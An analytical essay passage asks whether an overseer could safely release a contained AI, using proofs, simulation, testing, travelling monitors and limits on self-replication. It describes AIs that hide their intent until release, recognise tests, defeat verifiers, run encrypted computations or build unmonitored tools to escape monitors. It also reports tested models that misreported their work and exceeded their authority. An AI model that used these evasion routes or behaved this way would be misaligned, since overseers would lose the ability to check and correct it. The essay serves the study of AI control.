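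Alfonseca and colleagues were aware of this, so they assumed that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER replied that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that a very capable AI wouldn't need to. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to calculate, and nobody concludes that they are unpredictable in principle.

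Alfonseca and colleagues thought such restrictions would defeat the purpose of building a superintelligence, which they expected people to want for problems like epidemics and poverty. The overseer doesn't need the contained AI to solve anyone's problems, so it could accept a much more limited AI than a human customer would, although the AI might not want to be limited.

People also do most things without proof that they are safe. In the 2016 version of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues noted that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't eventually lead to nuclear war, yet people have good reason to feel safe opening one. They doubted that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. CSER conceded that a program may be predictable in principle but too complicated to predict in practice. Computability theory therefore doesn't rule out a proof about this AI, but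 it doesn't guarantee that the overseer will find one.

### Letting the AI supply the proof

The overseer could ask the AI to find the proof. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but a simple program can check a fully formal one line by line, because each line must either be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, so it doesn't matter that the AI once lied to its testers.

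Rice's theorem doesn't rule out knowing beforehand that the AI is safe, because the checker doesn't have to classify every program. It approves an AI that comes with a valid proof that it is safe, and leaves the rest undecided. A harmful AI could be released this way only if the checker had a bug or one of the proof's assumptions was false, though a harmless AI might have to stay under oversight because it couldn't find a proof.

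*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build a class of AIs that come with such proofs. The designer starts with a finite set of components that provably have some desired property and a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Any AI built from these components by these operations has the property, and the instructions for building it serve as the proof. Infinitely many AIs can be built this way. For example, if each layer of a neural network takes a fixed amount of computing, the network always finishes its calculation, however many layers the designer stacks.

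Their other construction works on any program that is certain to finish. A judge program inspects each output before it takes effect and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. The combined system is therefore safe by the judge's standard, whatever the program inside would have done.

The guarantee can fail if the program runs in a loop, acting, observing the result and acting again, as any AI living its own life would have to do. The judge might approve a hundred purchases of chemicals one at a time and never consider what they make together. Melo and colleagues also point out that a program that might run forever may never produce a final output to judge. They recommend forcing the whole system to stop after a limited number of steps, and mention 2⁸⁰ as a limit that might be manageable. That would be a lot to ask of an AI that wants to settle around another star, because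 it would have to agree to a date for its own death.

The AI in the opening case probably doesn't belong to any such class. The laboratory didn't build it with such a proof in mind, and its code may lack the structure a proof would need. The AI might have to rebuild itself from approved components or design a successor that qualified. The overseer could then release the result, but the AI that asked to leave might reasonably feel that a different AI had been released instead.

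### What the proof takes for granted

A proof about a program applies to the AI only if the AI's hardware runs that program correctly. Over ten thousand years, radiation will change stored bits and parts will wear out, so the AI may end up running a different program from the one in the proof. Error-correcting codes can make this very unlikely, but calculating how unlikely requires assumptions about the radiation and the parts.

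The proof also needs assumptions about how the AI's actions affect the world. A proof that the AI will never do anything it expects to cause serious harm doesn't cover harm it fails to foresee. If vacuum decay is possible, a well-meaning AI might start it with an experiment it believed to be safe. To rule that out, the proof would have to include the correct physics, which the overseer may not know.

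The definition of harm may be the hardest assumption to write down. In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, a program does harm when it calls HarmHumans(), so it is always clear whether harm has occurred. In practice, the definition would have to cover simulated people who may or may not be conscious, beings of a kind nobody has met, and companions designed to agree to their own destruction. Melo and colleagues think the main practical difficulty with their approach is defining the judge. Fox quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that anything precise is so remote from ordinary thought that it can't be what we really mean.

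The overseer could choose a definition of safety that is easy to make precise. For example, it might ask for a proof that the AI will never send a ship or a signal out of a certain region. That would protect the neighbours if the assumptions about hardware and physics hold, but it would allow a hell polis inside the region. A proof that the AI will never cause severe suffering would be far more useful, but nobody has a formal definition of suffering. Either proof would also have to cover whatever the AI builds, and the overseer would need to show that each generation of descendants passes its safety on to the next.

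### Running the future in advance

Simulation doesn't require a complete definition of harm, because the overseer can watch the simulated future and recognise cruelty in it. But it raises a moral problem, because a simulation accurate enough to predict the AI would amount to a second copy of it, and any victims in the simulation might suffer as real ones would.

Limited computing power is also a problem. If the overseer has a billion times the AI's computing power, it could simulate ten thousand years of the AI at its present size in about five minutes. But the AI will grow after release. If its computing power doubles every century, it will reach the overseer's present level after thirty doublings, or three thousand years. From then on, the overseer's present computers could not simulate the AI any faster than the AI would run. The overseer may grow as well, but it must decide with the computers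 it has now. Atkins had allowed that a Sysop couldn't simulate something bigger than itself, and a released AI might grow bigger than its overseer is now.

The overseer would also have to decide when to stop the simulation. Each further thousand years would take more computation, and the AI could still do harm after any year the overseer chose as the last. One simulation wouldn't be enough either, since a small difference at the start can lead to a very different history. The overseer could simulate many possible histories and count how many end badly, but this would only estimate the risk and couldn't guarantee that the AI is safe.

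The overseer would also have to simulate the AI's surroundings, including places it has never observed. It doesn't know whether there are animals on some distant planet, what another civilisation might say to the AI, or what would happen in an experiment that nobody has tried. It could simulate many possibilities, but the AI might behave well in all of them and badly in a situation the overseer hadn't thought of.

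The AI might also try to defeat the simulation. Melo and colleagues show how any verifier would fail against a program that runs a copy of the verifier on itself and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. The contained AI may be too small to run a copy of the overseer, but it may not need to. It can wait until it is released, infer that the overseer has judged it safe, and then misbehave. A simulation would expose this plan only if the simulated AI believed that its release was real.

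### A thousand clean tests

The overseer could instead test the AI many times and see how often it does something harmful. Suppose the AI passes all of 1,000 independent tests. If its chance of failing each one is *p*, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent. A higher failure rate would produce a perfect record less than 5 per cent of the time, so statisticians call 0.3 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. For *n* tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

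A failure rate of 0.3 per cent might be tolerable for a single decision, but the AI would make many decisions after release. At that rate, it would have a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in its next thousand opportunities. For the bound to guarantee at most a 1 per cent chance of any failure over *N* opportunities, the overseer needs about 300 × *N* tests without a failure, or 300 million tests for a million opportunities. No number of tests is enough if the AI will go on making dangerous decisions indefinitely.

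The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the AI will meet. A thousand versions of the same question may provide little more evidence than one. The ten quiet years in the opening case are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because an AI on a sealed bank of computers has few opportunities to hurt anyone.

The arithmetic may be too pessimistic because it counts every decision as a new chance of failure, whereas a good character might make an AI safe in almost every situation. An overseer could instead estimate what kind of AI it has. Suppose, for illustration, that the overseer starts with a 50 per cent probability that the AI is harmless, a 40 per cent probability that it is careless and fails one test in a hundred, and a 10 per cent probability that it is patient and will behave perfectly until it has left oversight.

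A careless AI would pass all 1,000 tests only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a perfect record practically rules it out. A patient AI would pass every time. After the tests, the overseer should be about 83 per cent confident that the AI is harmless and 17 per cent that it is patient. The tests have made the overseer more confident that the AI is safe, but also more confident that it is the most dangerous kind. Passing another million tests would hardly change these probabilities.

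### When the AI can tell that it is a test

A patient AI has to know, or at least guess well, when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves well because it recognises a test, the overseer learns nothing about what it would do elsewhere. If it recognises 990 of the 1,000 tests, only ten are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3 per cent to about 26 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the results don't set any bound.

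A superintelligent overseer has an advantage here because it controls everything the contained AI sees. It could simulate the AI's release, including the ship and the star, and watch what the AI did when it believed it was alone. But the AI would know the overseer could do this, so it might behave well for centuries until it was sure the release was real. The overseer would have to run the simulation for at least as long as the AI was prepared to wait.

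Human testers already deal with a milder form of the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, has separate sections on "metagaming" in evaluations and in training. Metagaming roughly means reasoning about the test or its scoring. Another section covers forecasting misbehaviour by simulating internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Tests based on ordinary work should be harder to recognise as tests than invented emergencies.

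Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested it without OpenAI's standard safeguards. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model carried out a simulated supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people use) in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. In some runs, Astra carried on after the testers told it the targets were off limits. Sometimes it identified an action as outside the rules but went ahead because it judged the action harmless.

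AISI cautioned that awareness of the simulation might have influenced some of this behaviour. Such awareness can make an AI look either better or worse than it is. An AI that realises its victims are imaginary may see no reason to hold back, so a bad result doesn't prove that it would do the same to real people. AISI still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions, which is fair, since a model that breaks rules whenever it believes nobody will be hurt could harm real people if that belief is wrong.

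OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and 0 per cent for Astra. The two tests used different tasks, so both sets of results can be accurate. But somebody choosing which model to trust would have picked Astra based on OpenAI's result and Sol based on AISI's. Astra's true rate on OpenAI's test could also be above zero. If the 0 per cent came from 100 independent cases, for instance, the upper bound on the true rate would be about 3 per cent.

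Even an AI that can't recognise tests may change after testing. The 3/*n* bound applies to the AI as it was during testing, and an AI that has rewritten its goals or its way of reasoning is in effect a new, untested one. The overseer could make the AI promise to stay as it is, but the tests would then also have to show that it would keep the promise for thousands of years and that it could tell harmless learning from a change that made the earlier results irrelevant.

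### A release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of how it had behaved in tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company had planned to launch it in October as part of ChatGPT and Codex. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and communicating what it had done.

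The evidence fell far short of showing that the model would cause a disaster. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not name. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved in being less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. The contained AI could pose a similar problem, since the determination that would help it survive alone around another star might also make it ignore limits.

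OpenAI could turn the model down on fairly modest evidence because refusing meant little more than a delay. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. If the overseer turns down the contained AI and later releases an improved version, the original may remain confined.

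OpenAI could also have corrected a mistaken approval more easily than the overseer could. Customers use ChatGPT through OpenAI's computers, so the company can monitor a model after launch and withdraw it if it misbehaves. The overseer could do neither after releasing the contained AI. It would therefore need much stronger evidence than OpenAI did to approve a release, but it would have to get that evidence while the AI still had a reason to behave well.

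## Could the overseer keep watching the AI and all its descendants?

The overseer could release the AI on weaker evidence of safety if it could keep watching after the AI left. It might observe from a distance or send a monitor along. Either way, it would also have to watch everything the AI built, and everything those descendants built in turn.

### Watching from afar

Suppose the AI settles in the nearest star system, Alpha Centauri, a little over four light years away, while the overseer watches through telescopes in the Solar System. If the AI starts building a weapon, the overseer sees it four years later. An order to stop takes another four years to arrive, so the AI receives it more than eight years after starting work. Physical help would take much longer to arrive. Alex Ellery, in *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), allows 50 years for a flight of five light years at a tenth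 of the speed of light.

If the AI simulated people who thought a thousand times as fast as humans do, the eight years before the order came would feel to them like more than eight thousand. The overseer might not know that these people existed. A telescope could detect a fleet under construction or the waste heat of a large computer, but the heat would look the same whether the AI was using the computer to prove theorems or to torture someone.

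An overseer watching from a distance can record some kinds of harm but can't prevent them. The prospect of punishment decades later might deter an AI that valued its own long future, but it would not deter a descendant that cared little about the future, or prevent an accident.

A lease would give the overseer more control from a distance. The AI's power plant would run only while it kept receiving signed permits from the overseer. If the overseer saw something terrible, it would stop sending permits, and the power would fail a little over eight years after the crime began. This limits how long a crime can last, but the AI would have all those years to try to break the lock that checks the permits. The lock would therefore need a guard on site, which is already a kind of escort.

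### A monitor that travels with the AI

In Yudkowsky's starship answer, the ship and everything the traveller built with its tools were part of the overseer's own system. A monitor that travelled with the AI could work the same way. It would control the hardware the AI runs on and the machines the AI acts through, and would refuse the AI's request only if the likely result was on a short list of serious harms. Any factory the AI built would also contain a monitor, and would install one in everything it made. Getting advice from home would take over eight years, so each monitor would have to decide for itself.

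The monitor would have to detect at least four kinds of act. Weapon-building is probably the easiest to detect, provided the monitor understands the relevant physics. Experiments that might start vacuum decay are harder, because recognising them may take physics that nobody has worked out yet. The monitor would also have to notice if the AI combined many harmless steps into a harmful one, or tried to make a tool with no monitor inside. Detecting unmonitored tools matters most for keeping control, because the AI could use just one to build everything the monitor would have refused.

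Cruelty to simulated minds happens inside a computation, so to find it, the monitor has to read the computation and recognise a suffering mind in it. Cryptographers already know how to compute with encrypted data without decrypting it, so the AI could in principle run a simulation that the owner of the hardware couldn't read. The monitor would therefore have to refuse to run anything it couldn't read. It would also have to read the AI's own thoughts, or at least any large enough to contain a person, because the AI might simulate its victims by thinking about them in enough detail.

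### Why the monitor must stay ahead

The AI could spend centuries looking for a gap in the monitor's defences, and the monitor would have to find the gap first. The monitor doesn't have to be better than the AI at everything, because checking a proof is easier than finding one, and whoever controls the hardware has a large advantage. But the AI can concentrate on one weak point while the monitor has to defend them all, so the monitor needs to be ahead overall by some margin.

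If the monitor's computing power stays fixed while the AI's doubles every century, the AI will erase even a thousandfold lead in about a thousand years. To keep its lead, the monitor must either limit the AI's growth or grow at the same rate, which it could do by claiming a share of every expansion. If it needed as much computing power as everyone it monitors combined, it would own half of all the computers in the new settlement.

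More power would not let the overseer foresee everything. Brian Atkins suggested that if a Sysop could not protect people from some danger, it would tell them and let them decide what to do. Jeff Bone (2001), in *Sysop yet again*, replied on the SL4 list that a warning early enough to be useful would require very detailed simulation, and that physics limits how accurate a simulation can be. An overseer clearly more powerful than the AI could still fail to predict what the AI's factories would do to a planet.

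Fehlinger pointed out in March 2001 that cooperation among the Sysop's clients makes it harder for the Sysop to stay ahead of them. To defeat a conspiracy, he argued, it must be able to out-think any group of clients acting together. The clients will want more computing power, whether they grow individually or multiply. If the Sysop lets them have it, it has to keep enhancing itself for a very long time, perhaps forever. Fehlinger worried that the Sysop might "mutate" in some unforeseen way in that time and need a "mid-Eternity course correction".

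Distance weakens this argument a little. Conspirators around different stars need years to exchange a message, so a local monitor only has to outthink those close enough to act together. But each local group can still grow, so its monitor must grow too.

The argument also assumes that a mind cannot grow without some risk to its character. An overseer might add identical computers for a long time and stay much the same. But to out-think clients who keep inventing new ways of thinking, it will probably need new ways of its own, and each redesign in effect replaces it with a successor. The overseer then has to worry about drift in itself as well as in the AI.

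### Who would check the overseer?

As remedies, Fehlinger mentioned programming the Sysop to stop operating once its clients had reached a certain level of development, or even to destroy itself so that it could never threaten them. Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly superintelligence would give up the role once the role no longer served Friendliness. That covers a sound overseer whose circumstances have changed, but Fehlinger had asked about an overseer that had gone wrong, which would have to use its failed judgement to examine itself.

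The clients could not check the Sysop, since it has to be more capable than all of them together. A second overseer of equal power could, but someone would have to check it too, and the two might collude. The Sysop could also preserve an early version of itself and wake it every thousand years to inspect its successor. The early version would be trustworthy if the original was, but it might not understand what it saw, and it would have to rely on a successor that could deceive it.

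Three overseers that decide by majority would be safer than one, provided they fail independently. If each has a one in a thousand chance of going bad over some period, the chance that at least two do is about three in a million. But three copies of the same design may all have the same flaw, and they would then vote together for the wrong thing.

### A million copies

Even if each copy of the AI is unlikely to go wrong, the chance that at least one does grows with the number of copies. Suppose the AI copies itself, then both AIs copy themselves, and so on. After *k* doublings there are 2ᵏ AIs, all of them copies except the first. If each copy has an independent probability *p* of dangerous drift, the probability that at least one of *n* copies drifts dangerously is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula that Yudkowsky's run of cards relied on.

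| Doublings | Copies made | Risk if *p* is one in a million | Risk if *p* is one in a million million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about a thousand | 0.1% | one in a billion |
| 20 | about a million | 65% | one in a million |
| 30 | about a billion | almost 100% | 0.1% |
| 40 | about a million million | almost 100% | 67% |

If each descendant has an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is still below 1 per cent after the population has doubled thirteen times, but above 99.9 per cent after twenty-three doublings. An overseer that waited for the first sign of trouble would have little time to act on it.

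Making each copy a million times more reliable moves the same risk from about the twentieth doubling to about the fortieth, because a million is roughly 2²⁰. The length of that delay depends on how fast the descendants multiply. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a probe that Robert Freitas designed around 1980. It would carry a 443-ton "seed" able to double itself in 53.7 years. At that rate, a millionfold improvement would delay the risk by a little over a thousand years.

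If the descendants keep multiplying, a monitor that catches most of the dangerous copies also only postpones the danger. Atkins told Bone that he did not see how preventing 99.999 per cent of bad things could be an unworthy goal, and Bone agreed that the goal was noble. A monitor that good would let through one dangerous copy in a hundred thousand, which would delay the danger by about seventeen doublings, or around 900 years on Freitas's figures. Atkins is right that this would be worth having.

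Even a population of constant size accumulates risk if it must keep replacing members that wear out. Bone illustrated this with an actuary's estimate that people would live only about 600 years on average if they died only from accidents. He concluded that over unlimited time the risk to any civilisation approaches certainty.

### When the total risk stays bounded

Bone's conclusion holds if the risk per year never falls below some fixed level. It need not hold if the risk keeps shrinking. Let *n*ᵢ be the number of copies made in the *i*th generation, and *p*ᵢ the probability that any one of them drifts dangerously. The expected number of dangerous copies over all generations is

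*S* = *n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂ + *n*₃*p*₃ + …

The probability of a dangerous copy ever appearing is at most *S*. An overseer can therefore keep the total risk below one in a thousand for ever by keeping *S* below one in a thousand. If *S* grows without limit and the failures are independent, a dangerous copy is certain to appear eventually, because the probability of avoiding one is at most *e*⁻ˢ, which shrinks towards zero.

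When the population doubles every generation, *n*ᵢ doubles too, so *S* stays finite if *p*ᵢ falls by a fixed factor greater than two each time. Suppose the first copy has a one in a million chance of dangerous drift, and that chance falls by a factor of four each generation. The generations then add 1, ½, ¼ and so on, in millionths, which comes to two in a million even though the population grows for ever.

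If each generation only halves the error rate, every generation adds another millionth to *S*, which grows without limit. That might still be good enough in practice, because making a copy for every atom in the observable universe would take about 266 doublings, and *S* would then be only 0.03 per cent.

The overseer could instead limit how many copies the AI and its descendants ever make. If each copy carries a one-in-a-million risk, a thousand copies carry a total risk of at most 0.1 per cent. The limit has to include replacements, and somebody or something has to enforce it on every descendant.

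### Shared errors and corrected errors

Failures may not be independent. Suppose the only danger is a hidden flaw that the first AI has a one in a million chance of carrying, and that every descendant would inherit. The chance that any of the AIs is dangerous then stays at one in a million however many times the population doubles. After twenty doublings, the expected number of dangerous AIs is about one, the same as with independent failures. But independent failures would usually produce no more than two or three dangerous AIs among about a million sound ones, while a shared flaw, if present, would make the whole population dangerous and leave no sound AIs to restrain it.

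Oversight is also less reliable if an AI and its monitor can fail for the same reason. If each has a one in a million chance of drifting, and harm requires both to drift, the chance of harm is one in a million million if the failures are independent. But a burst of radiation or a faulty update could affect both. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022), a mathematical study of how self-reproducing machines might prey on one another, describes a simpler version of this problem. If the part of a probe that recognises its own kind is tied to the part that consumes resources, a single mutation is more likely to damage both and turn the probe into a predator. An overseer would therefore want the monitor to share as little as possible with the AI it watches.

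Engineers can also correct random errors before they reach the next generation. Say the AI stores three copies of its goals, each with an independent one in a million chance of damage, and its successor adopts whatever at least two of them agree on. The successor can adopt the wrong goals only if at least two copies are damaged, and the probability of that is about three in a million million. With five copies it is about one in 10¹⁷. Each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate by a factor of hundreds of thousands, while the rate only has to fall by a factor of a little more than two each time the population doubles. A line that started with three copies and added another pair every seventeen doublings would keep *S* below one in a million for ever. Freitas's probe already had six redundant stores for its description of itself, and inspection robots called verifiers.

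Random damage therefore need not make dangerous drift inevitable. The arithmetic depends on the stored copies failing independently, the comparing machinery working correctly, and what each successor compares itself with. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* suggests defining a machine's own kind loosely enough to accept a small mutation. If each generation could differ from its parent by 1 per cent, a quantity could nearly triple in a hundred generations without any generation failing the comparison. Comparing every generation with the original would prevent this but would also preserve the original's mistakes.

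Error correction doesn't protect against changes the AI makes on purpose. In a 1991 paper, Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin expected artificial life to speed up its own evolution by modifying its own genetic material, as Taylor and Dorin recount in *More Recent Developments*, a chapter of their history of self-reproducing machines. An AI that can design minds would probably do the same. If it gave its successors new goals, redundant storage would preserve those goals as faithfully as the old ones.

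### How a mind might make sure its successors keep its goals

The AI has a motive to prevent some kinds of drift, since a successor with different goals won't pursue the AI's current ones. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent trusts its own later stages to keep them, so that the properties repeat through time like tiles across a floor.

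The parent can't establish this trust by predicting everything a more intelligent successor will do, because those predictions would require the successor's intelligence. Under what Demski and colleagues call the Vingean Principle, a theory of trust has to rely on the successor's general properties instead of its individual decisions.

Suppose the parent acts only when it has proved from certain axioms that the act is safe, and builds a successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. The parent would like to reason in three steps:

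1. The successor will act only if it has proved the act safe.
2. Whatever these axioms prove is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) that in the most straightforward formal version of this plan, the parent cannot take the second step because of Löb's theorem. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a system of axioms can prove "if this statement is provable from these axioms, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. A system that could prove that claim for every statement could prove it for 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it could then prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true, so the parent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

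The parent could start with a strong set of axioms and vouch for a successor with a slightly weaker set, and the successor could do the same. An AI that started with forty such levels could plan for forty generations, but the last generation could not approve any successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this obstacle but considered the problem only partly solved.

A parent that insists on this kind of proof will not get it, but that does not mean that goals must drift. An overseer that has to keep enhancing itself would have the same difficulty with its own successors. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply in the same way to an agent that reasons with probabilities, which can be very confident in its successor without a proof. He did not show that such an agent would keep its properties.

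Demski and colleagues sketch results of that kind for agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. In the simplest version, the agent starts by choosing a complete policy for what to do in every situation. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. If the world rewards agents only for their behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never has a reason to prefer rewriting itself.

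Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that makes all its decisions at once never has to trust a later version of itself. They also consider a more realistic agent that makes one decision at a time, but this agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too and get $5 less than it could have. To prove that this agent has no reason to rewrite itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that such problems never arise, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They say that theorems like these are still far from giving much practical advice.

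Even a perfect theorem about goal preservation would help the overseer only if the AI's goals were good to begin with, because the same reasoning would apply to bad ones. The AI might also care much more about passing on its goals than its safeguards. If it regards the monitor as imposed from outside, it has every reason to make successors that share its interest in mathematics, but no reason to make them tolerate being watched.

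### Would a prudent civilisation release self-reproducing probes?

Astronomers had argued about uncontrollable descendants well before the Sysop debate. Freitas and Merkle recount that in 1974 the computer scientist Michael Arbib proposed sending out machines that would reproduce each time they travelled a certain distance, forming an expanding sphere of constant density around their home planet. He then asked, "What if they start to mutate?"

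The physicist Frank Tipler (1980) used self-copying machines to argue that humans are alone in the galaxy. According to Taylor and Dorin, he assumed that any species interested in communicating between the stars would eventually build a machine that could copy itself and make anything else it had instructions for. A civilisation would only have to pay for the first few probes, because each would build the next ones from local materials, as Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) explains. The civilisation could also send them new designs by radio, so they would never become obsolete. A letter in The New York Review of Books, apparently Tipler's own, says that by both his calculations and Carl Sagan's, such a civilisation would fill the galaxy in less than a billion years. Since no probes have been found in the Solar System, Tipler concluded that nobody had ever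 sent any.

Sagan and William Newman (1983) replied that a prudent civilisation would never build such probes. An earlier Centauri Dreams article on the debate summarises their view that the probes would be too much like viruses, endangering their makers and every species they met. The forum post *Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI* describes how the feared mutation might lead the probes to destroy their home planet, or to overcome any reasonable limit on their reproduction and become a "technological cancer".

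The astronomer Frank Drake had already objected, in a letter in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), that Tipler treated whatever is possible as inevitable. Drake calculated that launching one probe at a tenth of the speed of light would take as much energy as the United States produced in a century. He thought most civilisations would rather use it to improve their own planets.

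Drake's reply and Sagan and Newman's can explain an empty sky only if every civilisation holds back, because a single reckless or confident one could fill the galaxy by itself. The overseer faces a narrower question, whether one prudent agent should release one potentially self-reproducing AI. On that question, Tipler's calculation supports Sagan and Newman, since a faster spread leaves less time to correct a mistake. Ellery more recently estimated that probes could settle the whole galaxy in 24 generations, over roughly a million years.

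Later writers disagreed about what copying errors would do. Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj, in another of the Physics Today letters, predicted that the mechanism that stops probes from attacking their own kind would eventually break down, and that the probes would then eat one another for materials. Axel Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argued that imperfect components cause copying errors, which build up until the machines stop working. Perfect accuracy takes resources, and any builder has limited resources and a limited lifespan, so he concluded that even the best design eventually fails this way. Each civilisation would then have only a small sphere of probes around it.

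If Kowald is right, errors would protect distant strangers from the AI, but not the minds its descendants created before breaking down. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* concludes instead that mutant predators would keep appearing but would not stop the probes from spreading. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) predicts fewer errors, since careful designers could protect machines from mutation at least as well as evolution protects organisms. All this work concerns fairly simple probes. An AI that understood its own design could repair many of the faults Kowald had in mind, so the overseer can't count on the AI's descendants dying out.

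Experiments with software show how selection acts on copying errors. Taylor and Dorin describe Tierra, a system that the ecologist Tom Ray built in the early 1990s, in which small programs competed for memory and processor time to copy themselves. Copying occasionally introduced errors, and programs that copied themselves faster came to dominate. Some lost the ability to reproduce alone and became parasites that used their neighbours' code to copy themselves. Nobody had designed them to do that. The AI's descendants would be very different from these tiny programs, but a copy with a safeguard that slowed its reproduction would be at a similar disadvantage against one that had lost the safeguard.

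That disadvantage threatens the most direct way of keeping *S* finite, which is to limit the number of generations. Human cells have such a limit because their telomeres, the protective ends of their chromosomes, get shorter with each division until the cells stop dividing. Ellery proposes a similar electromechanical counter for a probe, which would destroy the probe's memory when it reached the limit. As a backup, a program would sabotage the production of new control systems.

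A counter set at ten doublings would allow about a thousand copies. If one copy in a million had a broken counter, there would be about a 0.1 per cent chance of a line with no limit. Selection would then favour that line, much as a tumour grows when its cells escape the limit on their division. Ellery acknowledges that cancers sometimes get round the biological counter and says that probes would need several layers of protection, which nobody has yet worked out. Unlike the probes Ellery describes, the AI could also remove the counter deliberately.

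### Has an escorted AI been released?

By the strict definition it has not, but the AI might reasonably care less about the definition than about how it gets to live.

On that basis, there is a good case that escorted release is enough. Most people live under enforced laws against attacking their neighbours and do not think of themselves as prisoners. The AI would have its ship, its star and its mathematics. It could have companions and successors, and it could change its mind about all of them. The monitor could keep what it saw to itself, so no one who knew the AI would learn how it spent its time. Escorted release is much better than confinement in a sealed bank of computers, and it rules out only acts that the AI had no right to commit.

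The strongest objection to the monitor is that, to be effective, it might have to read the AI's thoughts, take half of everything it builds and inspect its descendants before they are created, none of which a police officer does to the public. It would refuse to run a private computation even if the computation was innocent, and might hold back the AI's growth even if the AI only wanted to prove harder theorems. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a power that is never used could still object, because the monitor would use its power every day. An escort that intervened only against serious harm would be much easier to accept, but the AI might eventually outgrow it.

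The monitor would also change over the centuries. It would have to grow with the AI and make more monitors to watch the AI's descendants, while the overseer at home would see only what the monitor had been doing years before. The monitor would then be a second overseer that the first could no longer reliably check.

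## Could it be sent where it can harm no one?

An overseer that couldn't trust a monitor for so long might look for a place where the AI can't affect anyone else and so doesn't need one. The overseer could send the AI so far away that light from it could never get back, seal it inside a simulated world, or give it its own universe.

### Beyond the reach of light

The space between galaxies is stretching, and the further away a galaxy is, the faster it recedes. The stretching is also speeding up, and cosmologists call the unknown cause dark energy. A light signal sent to a distant galaxy has to cross a gap that keeps growing, and if the galaxy is far enough away, the signal never arrives.

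Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, worked out where this limit lies. A signal sent from Earth today can reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls this region the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those we can observe, and loses about three every year.

Gravity holds some galaxies together against the expansion of the universe. Ours belongs to the Local Group, whose 55 members will stay within reach of one another. Other groups will pass out of reach in about 150 billion years, more than ten times the present age of the universe, and light can make hundreds of round trips between neighbouring groups before then. The AI in the opening case asked for a home around another star. If that star is in our galaxy, the expansion will never cut it off from the Sun.

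### The journey out

The overseer could make the separation happen sooner by sending the AI further away. Suppose the AI travels at almost the speed of light to a galaxy that is now *r* billion light years away. The journey uses up *r* of the 16.5 billion light years, so anything the AI sends from there can get only 16.5 − *r* billion light years further, which must be at least *r* for it to reach home. If *r* is more than about 8.2, the AI can neither return nor send a message home.

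The AI could still meet travellers who left home after it arrived, because they can also cover a distance of 16.5 − *r*. The two sides can no longer meet anywhere if *r* is greater than 2 × (16.5 − *r*), which is true when *r* is more than 11 billion light years.

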